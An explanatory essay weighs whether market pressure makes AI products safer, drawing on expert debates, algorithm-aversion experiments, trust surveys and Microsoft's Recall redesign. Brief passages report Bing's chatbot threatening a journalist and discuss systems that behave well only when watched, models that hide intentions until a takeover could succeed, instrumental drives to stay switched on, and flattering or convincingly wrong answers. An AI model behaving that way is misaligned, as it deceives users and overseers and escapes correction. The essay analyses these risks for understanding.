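# Will market pressure keep opaque, unpredictable AI away from consumers?

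## The argument that users will reject AI they cannot predict or control

Companies sell the public artificial intelligence (AI) products such as chatbots like ChatGPT, recommender systems that choose which videos or posts each person sees, driverless taxis, and agents that run code or send messages with little supervision. Engineers train these systems on large amounts of data, and often cannot explain why a system produced a given output or predict what it will do in a new situation. Some people fear that such products will harm the public. Others reply that market pressure will largely remove this danger, because people abandon products they cannot predict or control, and firms that want to stay in business will build better ones.

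This argument rests on market pressure, meaning the gain or loss of customers, revenue or reputation that a firm faces because of how users respond to its product. Market pressure works on some goods. For example, a toaster that burns bread at random does not stay on sale for long. It is much less clear whether market pressure works on AI, and on which faults.

In its strongest form, the argument is that people use AI to get something done, and a system that surprises them wastes their time, costs them money or embarrasses them. They tell others, journalists report the worst cases, and rivals advertise their own products as dependable. This can happen even if consumers don't understand AI and regulators don't foresee what might go wrong. Firms that expect this reaction have a reason to test before release, so the pressure also affects products that never reach customers. It should grow as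 AI improves, because a surprise does more harm when a person has handed over more of the work. For example, users will mind an agent paying the wrong invoice more than a chatbot inventing a recipe.

### Opaque, unpredictable and uncontrollable

People who make this argument often conflate three properties. A system is opaque if its users cannot find out why it produced a given output, unpredictable if they cannot foresee what it will do, and uncontrollable if they cannot stop it or change its behavior. Few drivers could explain how their anti-lock brakes work, but the brakes respond in much the same way at every hard stop, and drivers are content with them. Dice are easy to understand, but nobody can predict a throw. A train passenger knows the route in advance but cannot change it.

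Opacity alone therefore gives users little reason to leave. Most will be satisfied with an opaque system that is reliable enough, and they may want an explanation only when it fails. The argument is more convincing about products that surprise people or ignore their instructions. But it doesn't cover products that are predictable and still bad for the people who use them, such as cigarettes.

### The five steps

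Five things have to happen for market pressure to make a product safer. A navigation app that keeps sending drivers down a closed road can illustrate them.

1. Users notice the fault. The driver reaches the barrier and sees that the app was wrong.
2. They mind it. The driver misses a train and is angry.
3. They can leave. Another app is free and takes a minute to install.
4. Their response costs the firm more than a repair would. Enough drivers switch that the lost income exceeds the price of correcting the map.
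5. The firm repairs the fault rather than hiding it. It corrects the map, and does not simply remove the button for reporting bad routes.

If each of the five steps held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in about one case in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The steps are not independent, however. A fault that does spectacular damage is easy to notice, easy to resent and expensive to ignore, so all five steps may hold for it, while several may fail together for a less visible fault. The calculation shows only that a conclusion can be improbable even when each of the five steps leading to it is plausible.

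Economists have names for most of the ways this chain of steps can fail. Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a declining product: exit (leaving it) and voice (complaining about it). Either can put pressure on a firm, though complaints carry less weight when the firm knows that the complainers have nowhere else to go. Switching costs and network effects both obstruct the third step. A switching cost is the time, money, data or contacts a user loses by moving to a rival. A network effect makes a service more valuable to each user as the number of other users rises, so a person who leaves alone loses touch with everyone who stays.

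Market pressure is weaker for credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Much medical advice is a credence good, as is a chatbot's answer to a question that the user could not have checked. Market pressure is also weaker when the harm is an externality. An externality is a cost or benefit, such as exhaust fumes, that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The people harmed cannot stop buying the product because they are not customers, and the customers may be perfectly happy with it.

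### Customers, courts and reputations

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made this argument in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). He described a domestic robot that has to feed the children because a parent is late from work. The fridge is empty, and the robot has not learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value, so it cooks the cat. Russell imagined the newspaper headline and said that this one incident "would be the end of the domestic robot industry". He concluded that firms have a huge incentive to get human values right long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine.

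Russell took the danger seriously. Most of the talk concerns the harm that machines could do by pursuing a fixed, badly specified objective, and the economic incentive is one of his reasons for thinking the problem can be solved. His remedy is a robot that remains uncertain about what people want. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* recounts a version of the story in which such a robot would call the mother to ask whether it may cook the cat.

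The cat is an easy case for the five steps because a cooked pet is impossible to miss, everyone would object, and a household that has managed without a robot can do so again. Russell's prediction also raises a problem for the market argument. If one firm's mistake can destroy a whole industry, each firm bears only part of the damage its carelessness would cause, so it has less reason to be careful than the industry as a whole. The prediction remains largely untested. Fortune's *Beyond the CES hype* (2026) observed that most smart home devices still do not move around the home, and that no robot yet unpacks the groceries.

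The economist Robin Hanson made the case more generally in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette. He wrote that the large organisations that supply AI monitor and test it in detail because testing is cheap and they are liable for any damage or embarrassment the AI causes. Law and competition push them towards systems that behave lawfully and give customers more of what they want. When a system's values turn out wrong, its makers and their customers bear most of the harm, so both have reason to look for problems early. Hanson conceded that firms sometimes cheat customers without their noticing, or hurt everyone a little through pollution, but he considered such cases rare. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the makers, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

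Hanson relies here on competition and legal liability, but only competition is market pressure. A court can make a firm compensate an injured person who never bought its product, even when every customer is satisfied. AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, an explanatory page on AI risk, illustrates both mechanisms with a household robot that stabs its owner instead of putting a knife in the dishwasher. The family sues the manufacturer and buys another brand. Both remedies assume that courts and rival brands still exist afterwards, which is a poor assumption if an AI system is capable of overthrowing the legal order. Hanson is not much worried about such a coup because he expects AI to progress through many small, widely distributed advances.

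Readers on the forum LessWrong, discussing the essay in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, questioned another premise, that makers and customers roughly choose the values an AI system acts on. One commenter thought current technology didn't come close to allowing this. Another said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, clearly behaved better than the raw model reportedly had before its final training. The same commenter acknowledged that the good behavior might be deception but thought this unlikely.

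Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023) that safety work gives an AI company a competitive advantage. His main example was GPT-4, on which OpenAI had spent six months doing safety research, risk assessment and iteration. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual responses. ChatGPT had grown to over 100 million users without OpenAI having to take it down. By contrast, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because it made racist remarks, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days in November 2022 because it made up academic papers. Belfield disclosed that OpenAI had acknowledged him in its safety documentation for GPT-4.

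These cases show that public embarrassment can get a product withdrawn very fast. They are weaker evidence that losing customers has the same effect, since Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before any such loss could have shown up in the accounts. Public complaints, amplified by the press, are the likelier cause. Belfield also makes the stronger claim that safety was the key to ChatGPT's success, but he doesn't give enough evidence for it. He mentions the interface and word of mouth as other causes and has no way of separating their effects from that of safety. Some of the evidence in his article also fits his argument poorly. Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team while it was promoting its new models. And when Meta's LLaMA model spread to the message board 4chan, the disinformation and hate that Belfield expected to follow would have mainly harmed people who weren't using it.

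Another of his examples shows how hard it can be to judge the fifth step. Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then threatened him. Microsoft limited the number of messages in an exchange, and Bing stopped answering questions about itself. If shorter conversations produced fewer erratic replies, the limit was a safer design, meaning a change that lowers the rate or severity of harm. The second change is more ambiguous, because it may have prevented some bad replies or may only have removed one of the easier ways to provoke them in public.

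Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made a similar case for its own business. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, a co-founder, as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'", and reports that over 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude. Kahn's Fortune article *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the emphasis on safety with helping the company win over big business. This gives the argument some support, but large businesses, unlike typical consumers, can run trials before they buy, write guarantees into a contract and employ people to check the results. According to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, however, Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, grew concerned during his time at OpenAI that market incentives could help undermine safety.

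A further objection to Belfield is that, although safety sells, commercial incentives drive a firm to make its system appear to do what users want. That is different from making a system that really does what they want, or one that will keep doing so as it becomes more capable. On this view, firms will spend heavily to avoid another Bing, because anyone could see what was wrong with Bing, but they have much less commercial reason to study a system that behaves well only while it predicts that someone is checking.

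Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the training methods that Belfield recommends, could produce faults that users do not notice. In this method, people rank a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the kind that people prefer. If those people cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the training favours convincing answers even when they are wrong. Users would then see no reason to reject the product, so the fault would not create market pressure on the firm to fix it. The objection also matters for research funding, because firms are most likely to work on the safety problems that cost them sales even without outside funding.

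### Developers who correct what they find

Another optimistic argument relies on developers and hardly mentions customers. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on AI and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it at a press event in Paris. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said, as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). He compared worrying about human-level AI with asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. He has also argued that, at worst, nobody will find a way to make such systems safe, and so nobody will deploy them.

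LeCun's claim holds if developers "realize" the danger before release and then stop, even with rivals close behind. Market pressure might give them a reason to stop, but it cannot reveal the danger in time, because customers do not use the product until after the decision to release it.

Rohin Shah has a more detailed version. In 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, he put the chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention at 90% (Bergal 2019, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*). He expected development to be fairly gradual and researchers to correct safety issues as they came up. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah, by then head of AGI (artificial general intelligence) alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, still thought developers would see many of the problems in advance and do something about them.

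Shah's claim can be true where the market argument is false. An engineer with access to a model's internals may find a fault that no customer would detect, and fix it even though no sale depends on it. The reverse can also happen, when a firm knows of a fault but leaves it alone until customers protest. Evidence that developers fix faults therefore does not by itself show that users made them do it.

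Shah himself cautioned that AI systems will at some point go from too weak to take over to strong enough, and that a system that recognised this change might do nothing suspicious until it could succeed. Methods that developers had refined on weaker systems would have to keep working on the stronger ones. He also told 80,000 Hours that he is not much reassured by how steerable present models are, because the problems that first worried him, such as overseeing a system whose arguments people struggle to follow, have mostly not arrived yet. If he is right, customers' satisfaction with present models is even weaker evidence about later systems.

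In the same interview, Shah discussed AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by one person that rates AI companies on their precautions against severe catastrophes. He suggested that if companies came to accept a scorecard like this as legitimate, they might compete for higher ratings and advertise themselves as the safest. This could strengthen market pressure, since an expert would be judging a credence good on the buyers' behalf. Shah was not sure that the scorecard serves a useful function yet.

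### Russell and LeCun on the Facebook feed

Russell and LeCun had already argued over a real product in 2019, in a long Facebook discussion. It followed an article in which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador maintained that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and to acquire power.) LeCun wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. He compared the concern to warning that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

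Another participant, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi, asked why people would build machines that do not share their values. Russell replied that they do so all the time, citing social media feeds that select content to maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and, about two years earlier, had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had stopped only after putting the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day, and had stopped because the objective was wrong. LeCun found this unremarkable and said that people act to correct bad side effects when they emerge.

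Russell showed that a rich and technically capable firm had given an enormously influential system a bad objective, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only stupid people would do so. He did not show that such mistakes are beyond repair, and he granted that Facebook had been able to reset this one. LeCun, who was describing his own employer, showed that a firm can change an objective after release, but not that the new objective served users better or that the correction came before serious harm.

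The exchange proves very little about market pressure in either direction. Neither man said that users had left Facebook or that fear of losing them had prompted the change. Journalists, advertisers, politicians or the company's own staff could have influenced it. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought that commercial motives could work against safety, because people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

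Russell also explained why he expected this kind of harm to be hard to correct from outside. A government can measure air pollution fairly easily and charge the polluter, but when a system manipulates people's preferences and beliefs, it is very hard to assess the costs or set taxes or fines that might offset them. Users themselves may see nothing to complain about once their preferences have shifted.

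LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, and concluded that objectives must be open to revision whenever bad effects emerge. Yoshua Bengio, who did most to moderate the discussion, agreed with much of this but worried about the timing. He wrote that while the agents involved were weak, a badly chosen objective did only limited, local harm. More powerful tools and organisations can exploit gaps in their rules more easily and do more damage, which leaves less time to react.

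## Experiments and surveys on distrust of algorithms

Market pressure depends on people turning away from a product after it has disappointed them. Psychologists have studied a version of this reaction called algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms a person. In this research, "algorithm" means any formula or fixed procedure for turning data into a forecast, and most of the experiments used something far simpler than a chatbot. The results support the market argument's claim that people mind a machine's mistakes once they see them, but give less support to its assumption that those people will stop using the product.

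### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known experiments are the five that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one, 361 people came to a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and played admissions officers. They read short files on real business students, with details such as test scores and essay quality, and estimated how successful each student had been, as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model to forecast the students' success from the same information.

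The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and also saw the right answers. A third did both, so they could compare themselves with the model, and the fourth had no practice. All participants then had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten more forecasts. Each forecast that counted earned a dollar if it came within five percentiles of the right answer. Collins, who reanalysed the raw data in *An example data analysis*, gives the number in each group who chose the model.

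| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

About two-thirds of people bet on the model when they had not seen its forecasts, but only about a quarter did when they had. People lost money by betting on their own forecasts, which earned $1.38 on average, when the model's would have earned $1.78. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human. Making practice forecasts, which showed people their own mistakes, barely changed their choices. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the group without practice and 2.49 in the group that had seen the model's forecasts. Practice made no clear difference to people's confidence in themselves.

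Vanity explains only part of this. In another of the experiments, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had watched the model make forecasts were again less likely to choose it. Still, participants in this experiment were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than the earlier participants had been to choose it over themselves.

The effect was smaller in a different task. Dietvorst and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but people who had watched the model still chose it less often. In an experiment with 1,036 participants, some thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Within this group, 55% of those who had watched the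 model chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not. In a similar experiment with 410 participants, the difference among people who had seen the model outperform them was small enough to be due to chance. Users may therefore forgive an algorithm's errors more readily when its advantage is large, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

Disappointment could also be part of the explanation. In the larger airline experiment, people without practice expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. They also greatly overestimated their own abilities, though discovering this didn't lead them to choose the model.

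These experiments are good evidence that people notice and mind an algorithm's errors when someone points them out. Outside the laboratory, often nobody does. The participants learned the right answer after every practice forecast, but buyers of a credence good may never learn it. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see, or that operate out of sight, such as one a doctor consults for a patient.

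Giving up the model was also unusually easy. Participants had to enter their own forecasts whichever option they chose, so the model saved them no work. Much of the appeal of a chatbot or a coding agent is the work it saves, and people who give it up have to do that work themselves. This is one of the main reasons annoyed customers stay, and it was absent from the experiments.

Even when the reaction is strong, it may push firms in an unhelpful direction. Participants in the admissions task abandoned a better forecaster for a worse one because they had seen the better one fail. A company with customers like these would profit from avoiding conspicuous errors, and it might lose business if it reduced its total errors but made a few more conspicuous ones. Avoiding conspicuous errors can still make a product safer when they are also the dangerous ones, as with the robot and the cat.

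### How much control people want

Many people say they dislike the lack of control they have over AI, and a firm could respond by letting users correct the system's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested how much people needed to be able to correct an algorithm they knew was flawed before they would accept it. Participants estimated how high school students had scored on a standard maths test, again in percentiles, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers told them in advance that the available statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

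In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when people could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The researchers then reduced the permitted adjustment. Among 816 people on Mechanical Turk, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% chose it, as did 71% of those with a limit of five and 68% of those with a limit of two. Most people did not use their full allowance. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by five on average, and those with a limit of two moved them by 1.3.

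Participants could adjust the model's forecasts by at most two percentiles, while the model missed by 17.5 on average. Even if a participant made every adjustment in the right direction and to the full extent, the average error would still be at least 15.5. Yet allowing these adjustments raised the proportion willing to rely on the model from under half to more than two-thirds. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome and were fairly insensitive to how much they had.

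Participants who could adjust the model relied on it more, which reduced their errors because the model was better at the task than they were. But more freedom did not always help. In an earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues described a version with the airline task and 1,040 people. People were about as likely to use the model when they could overrule 10 forecasts completely (77%) as when they could adjust every forecast slightly (75%), but those who could overrule forecasts did no better on average than people who could change nothing, because they made good forecasts worse.

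The same preference could also keep people using a bad product. If a sense of control is enough to stop users from leaving, a firm can add a slider or a feedback button at little cost and has less reason to fix the underlying fault. YouTube's controls over recommendations raise this problem in practice. The experiments don't show how far a firm could take this, because participants knew exactly how much they could change and the researchers never offered a control that did nothing.

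Control also affected how people felt once they knew the results. In another experiment, 818 people made 10 forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for the next 10. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. This matters for market pressure because users should be most inclined to leave when they discover mistakes.

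None of this is peculiar to machines. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

### Advice from an algorithm or from people

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed that it came from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

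weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely. In the simplest experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph and then received an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some heard that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others heard that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average of those guesses. The weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. At those rates, someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on the same advice from people.

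The preference also held for matters that might seem less suited to calculation. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave a weight of 0.37 to advice from an algorithm and 0.21 to advice from other participants. When 286 people predicted how much one stranger would be attracted to another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice. In another version of the photograph task, 39 of the 52 people who could choose their adviser picked the algorithm over another participant.

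All these participants followed a system that Logg and colleagues deliberately presented as a black box, without explaining how it reached its answers. This is fairly direct evidence that opacity alone doesn't put people off.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in the advice experiments never saw the algorithm fail, and nearly two-thirds of the Wharton participants who had not seen the model perform chose it. People seem to begin with a favorable view of algorithms and revise it when they see errors. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and found that people's preference for an algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment rather than another person's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

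If these findings carry over to chatbots, users who know the subject are best able to resist a bad answer because they can see the mistake. A lawyer who asks about her own field is much like the participants who watched the model fail. A tenant who asks about an eviction notice is more like the participants who guessed the stranger's weight, because he knows of no past errors and has little confidence in his own view. He needs more protection than the lawyer but is less likely to put pressure on the firm. Neither set of experiments used chatbots, though, and fluent prose may affect people differently from a number on a screen.

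In a more recent experiment, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people online to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they knew about whether the answers came from a human or an algorithm. Participants did not systematically favor the human answers. This is somewhat closer to how consumers use chatbots, but judging answers in a survey is still very different from relying on a chatbot for months after some of its advice has gone wrong.

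Antoniou also distinguishes two possible reasons for aversion: people may believe that the algorithm is less able, or they may simply dislike choosing it. The difference matters to a firm deciding whether to repair a fault, because a repair may win back customers who left because they thought the product was inaccurate, but it will not win back those who object to machines on principle. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) discusses several possible causes, including a wish for agency and moral or emotional qualms, and better engineering would do little about some of these.

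Later work by Dietvorst suggests that people don't always avoid what they cannot predict. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, he and the doctoral student Soaham Bharti found that people may accept the more erratic performance of human forecasters, especially in uncertain situations, because they will risk a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one. If so, some customers would accept an unpredictable product as long as its best results were good enough, and a firm that made the product steadier but duller could lose them. People who try an image generator ten times to get one striking picture behave this way, though they would presumably be less tolerant of unpredictability in a system that pays their bills.

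### Using AI without trusting it

Experiments measure a single choice in a controlled setting, but surveys cover people who already use AI in their daily lives, and many of them do so without much trust in it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, carried out a survey for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024, and more than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, a summary of the same survey, puts the share willing to trust AI systems at 46%. Yet 66% said they used AI regularly, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025).

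If 66% of respondents use AI regularly and 54% are not willing to trust it, the two groups add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must use AI regularly without being willing to trust it. The true overlap could be much larger. For example, Melbourne Business School (2025) found that half of Australians use AI regularly and 65% expect benefits from it, but their trust in it is low.

The figure for use counts people who report "intentionally using AI on a regular basis" for personal, work or study purposes, while the figure for trust concerns willingness to trust AI systems in general. Someone who translates menus with an app every day and would hate to have an algorithm decide on her mortgage can truthfully report that she uses AI regularly and does not trust it. Her distrust puts no pressure on the company that makes the translation app.

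People can also distrust a product and still use it, provided that checking its output is quick. Suppose a letter takes 30 minutes to write by hand. A chatbot produces a draft almost at once, and reading it carefully takes five minutes. If three drafts in four are usable, the writer saves 25 minutes on each of those and loses five on the fourth, an average saving of 17.5 minutes per letter. Even if only one draft in five were usable, which would give the writer good reason to distrust the chatbot, using it would still save an average of one minute per letter.

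This calculation holds only if the writer can recognise a bad draft. If she misses some errors, she will count those drafts as successes and overestimate how useful the chatbot is. People may also judge an answer by how pleasant it is to read, a weakness that favours flattering chatbots.

Use and distrust could rise together over time. As AI tools become cheaper or more capable, more people try them and see mistakes they would otherwise only have heard about. The Wharton participants lost confidence in the model this way after watching it make 15 forecasts. A single survey cannot show whether this is happening to the public, but if it is, that would explain how a product could gain customers while its reputation declined.

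When an employer buys an AI assistant and requires staff to use it, even employees who think it makes their work worse may count as regular users. They can complain, but to stop using it they may have to find another job. The supplier's income depends on the manager who signs the contract, and that manager may hear more about the hours saved than about the errors that staff quietly correct. The 66% figure combines personal, work and study use, so it does not show how many people were free to stop. Jersey Finance reports that only 40% of respondents said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

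Many people cannot be sure which products to abandon if they distrust AI. Melbourne Business School reports that about half of survey respondents said they did not feel they understood AI, or when and how it is used. A person who does not realise that software ranked her job application cannot blame the company that made the software for its mistakes.

Distrust can reduce a seller's income without reducing the number of regular users. People who distrust a chatbot may use it only for minor tasks, refuse to pay for it, or decline to let an agent act on their behalf. Some of the public's unease also leads to political demands instead of lost sales. Only 43% of respondents thought that current regulation was adequate, and Jersey Finance describes a public mandate for national and international rules. These demands are what Hirschman calls voice, and many of them go to governments, which can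 act even when customers keep using the product.

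## Recall, the AI Pin and Cruise: three AI products redesigned or withdrawn

Many people distrust AI and use it anyway, so surveys cannot show whether distrust ever costs a firm enough to make it change a product. Products that firms did change or withdraw are a better test. Three well-known examples are Recall, a Microsoft feature that keeps a searchable record of what appears on a PC's screen; the AI Pin, a wearable assistant from the startup Humane; and the driverless taxis of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary.

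These cases are among the best evidence for the market argument, since each firm redesigned or withdrew a product it had spent heavily on. But paying customers clearly caused the outcome only for the AI Pin. Security researchers and data regulators objected to Recall before the public could use it, and a state agency took Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

### Recall before its release

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, as a feature of its Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers with a chip for running AI locally. Recall took a screenshot every few seconds, and software on the PC extracted the text so the owner could search for a web page, slide or message they only half remembered. Microsoft planned to release a preview on June 18 and said the screenshots would never leave the computer.

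Regulators responded within two days. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), announced that it was asking Microsoft about the safeguards. Its Irish counterpart, Microsoft's main privacy enforcer in the European Union, told Fortune (2024) that it had also contacted the company. According to the BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots*, Microsoft said in its defence that Recall was optional and that a hacker would need to get hold of the device, unlock it and sign in before seeing anything.

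The security researcher Kevin Beaumont disputed this in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. He ran Recall on a PC without the special chip and found that it stored everything it read in a plain-text database. The PC's encryption would protect the data from someone who stole the laptop, but not from malicious software running while the owner was logged in, which is how criminals usually steal data. Beaumont tested this on his own machine with a common type of password-stealing program. Microsoft's security software detected the program but took over ten minutes to deal with it, by which time the program had stolen his Recall data.

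He also objected that Recall was on by default, that another account on the same computer could read its database, and that the database kept messages the owner had deleted. Privacy specialists told him they were extremely worried about households where one partner abuses the other.

Ordinary users would have had trouble noticing most of this. Recall could still find the lost web page while a thief copied the database, and nothing on the screen would have looked wrong. Beaumont also expected some victims to blame the wrong company. If criminals collected an insurer's customer records from the PCs of people who had viewed them, the public would assume the insurer had been careless. Recall's security was therefore a credence good, and users depended on someone like Beaumont to judge it for them.

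### What Microsoft changed

On June 7, less than three weeks after the announcement, Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless the owner turned it on, add encryption, and require owners to prove they were present before searching. Six days later it dropped the June 18 release and decided to test Recall first with Windows Insiders, volunteers who try unfinished versions of Windows. Microsoft announced both changes in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024).

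The redesign took much longer than that. In September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a system that encrypts the pictures and the database and processes them in an isolated part of the computer's memory. The company's own attack specialists had spent months trying to break in, and an outside firm had tested the system separately. Insiders received the preview in November 2024, and the broad release followed in April 2025, according to GeekWire (2025). The table sets the main criticisms beside the changes.

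| Criticism in 2024 | Version released in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Recall was on unless the owner turned it off | It is off unless the owner turns it on, and owners can remove it |
| Malicious software and other accounts could read the database | The database is encrypted, and opening it requires Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN |
| Recall stored financial details | A filter, on by default, reduces the storage of passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers |
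| Deleted messages stayed in the database | Owners can delete material by date, app or website, and limit how long Recall keeps it |

The last change is the weakest, because someone who deletes a message still has to remember that Recall may hold a copy. But together the changes make Recall safer, not just better presented, because fewer people have a database to steal and those databases are harder to steal.

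Researchers still disagree with Microsoft about how secure the new version is. Alexander Hagenah, who had demonstrated weaknesses in the original, reported in March 2026 that he could again extract Recall's contents, although he considered the encryption itself sound. Microsoft replied that his finding was within Recall's documented design and was not a vulnerability, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Even if Hagenah is right, Recall is now off by default rather than on, so people who never turn it on have no Recall data for an attacker to extract.

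### Who made Microsoft change it

Microsoft said it made the June changes in response to customer feedback, and wrote that it had "heard a clear signal" even before Recall was available to customers. People could not yet stop using Recall, but they could decide against buying the Copilot+ computers. Beaumont counted ten models on sale at the time and warned Microsoft that it was risking trust in its Copilot and security brands.

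This fits the claim that market pressure can work in advance, when a firm fears what customers will do. But Microsoft had other reasons to act. Two regulators were asking questions, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had recently told all staff to put security ahead of any conflicting priority. Nobody outside the company can say how much each reason mattered.

The case also shows the limits of anticipated market pressure. Microsoft had good reason to expect a bad reaction to software that photographs the screen every few seconds, yet it announced Recall with the database in plain text. It made the design secure only after critics had publicly explained what was wrong.

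Delay probably cost Microsoft less than it would have cost a company with only one product. According to Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), Copilot+ PCs made up 15% of premium laptops sold in the United States in the last quarter of 2024, months before most owners could get Recall. Microsoft could sell the computers while it fixed Recall. A startup whose only product had the same fault would have had to ship it or earn nothing, and AI developers face a similar choice when they consider withholding a new model.

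The first of the five steps held only because researchers noticed the problems. The second almost certainly held, given the public reaction. The third and fourth were never properly tested, because Microsoft acted before customers could leave and before anyone could measure lost sales. The fifth held, because Microsoft fixed most of the problems critics had identified.

### Recall after its release

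Once Recall was available, people could reject it by leaving it off, and other software companies helped them avoid it. In May 2025 the encrypted messaging app Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots by default on Windows 11 (jlund, Signal, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, 2025). The browser Brave and the ad blocker AdGuard also introduced blocks, and AdGuard called the idea of background screen captures "unsettling" (Engadget, *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default*).

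Unlike Microsoft's opt-in, Signal's setting protects people who message a Recall user. Suppose Ann sends Ben a private message on Signal and Ben has turned on Recall. He has agreed to the recording, but she hasn't, and she may not know about it. The harm to her is an externality, and she cannot remove it by changing her own computer or refusing to buy a Copilot+ PC. Signal blocks the screenshots on Ben's computer unless he changes the setting.

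Early in 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea. The company was also reconsidering some of the Copilot assistant buttons it had added to Windows apps. Users had complained about these for months, and in November 2025 thousands of people replied angrily when the head of Windows said it would become an "agentic" operating system, one in which AI agents act for the user.

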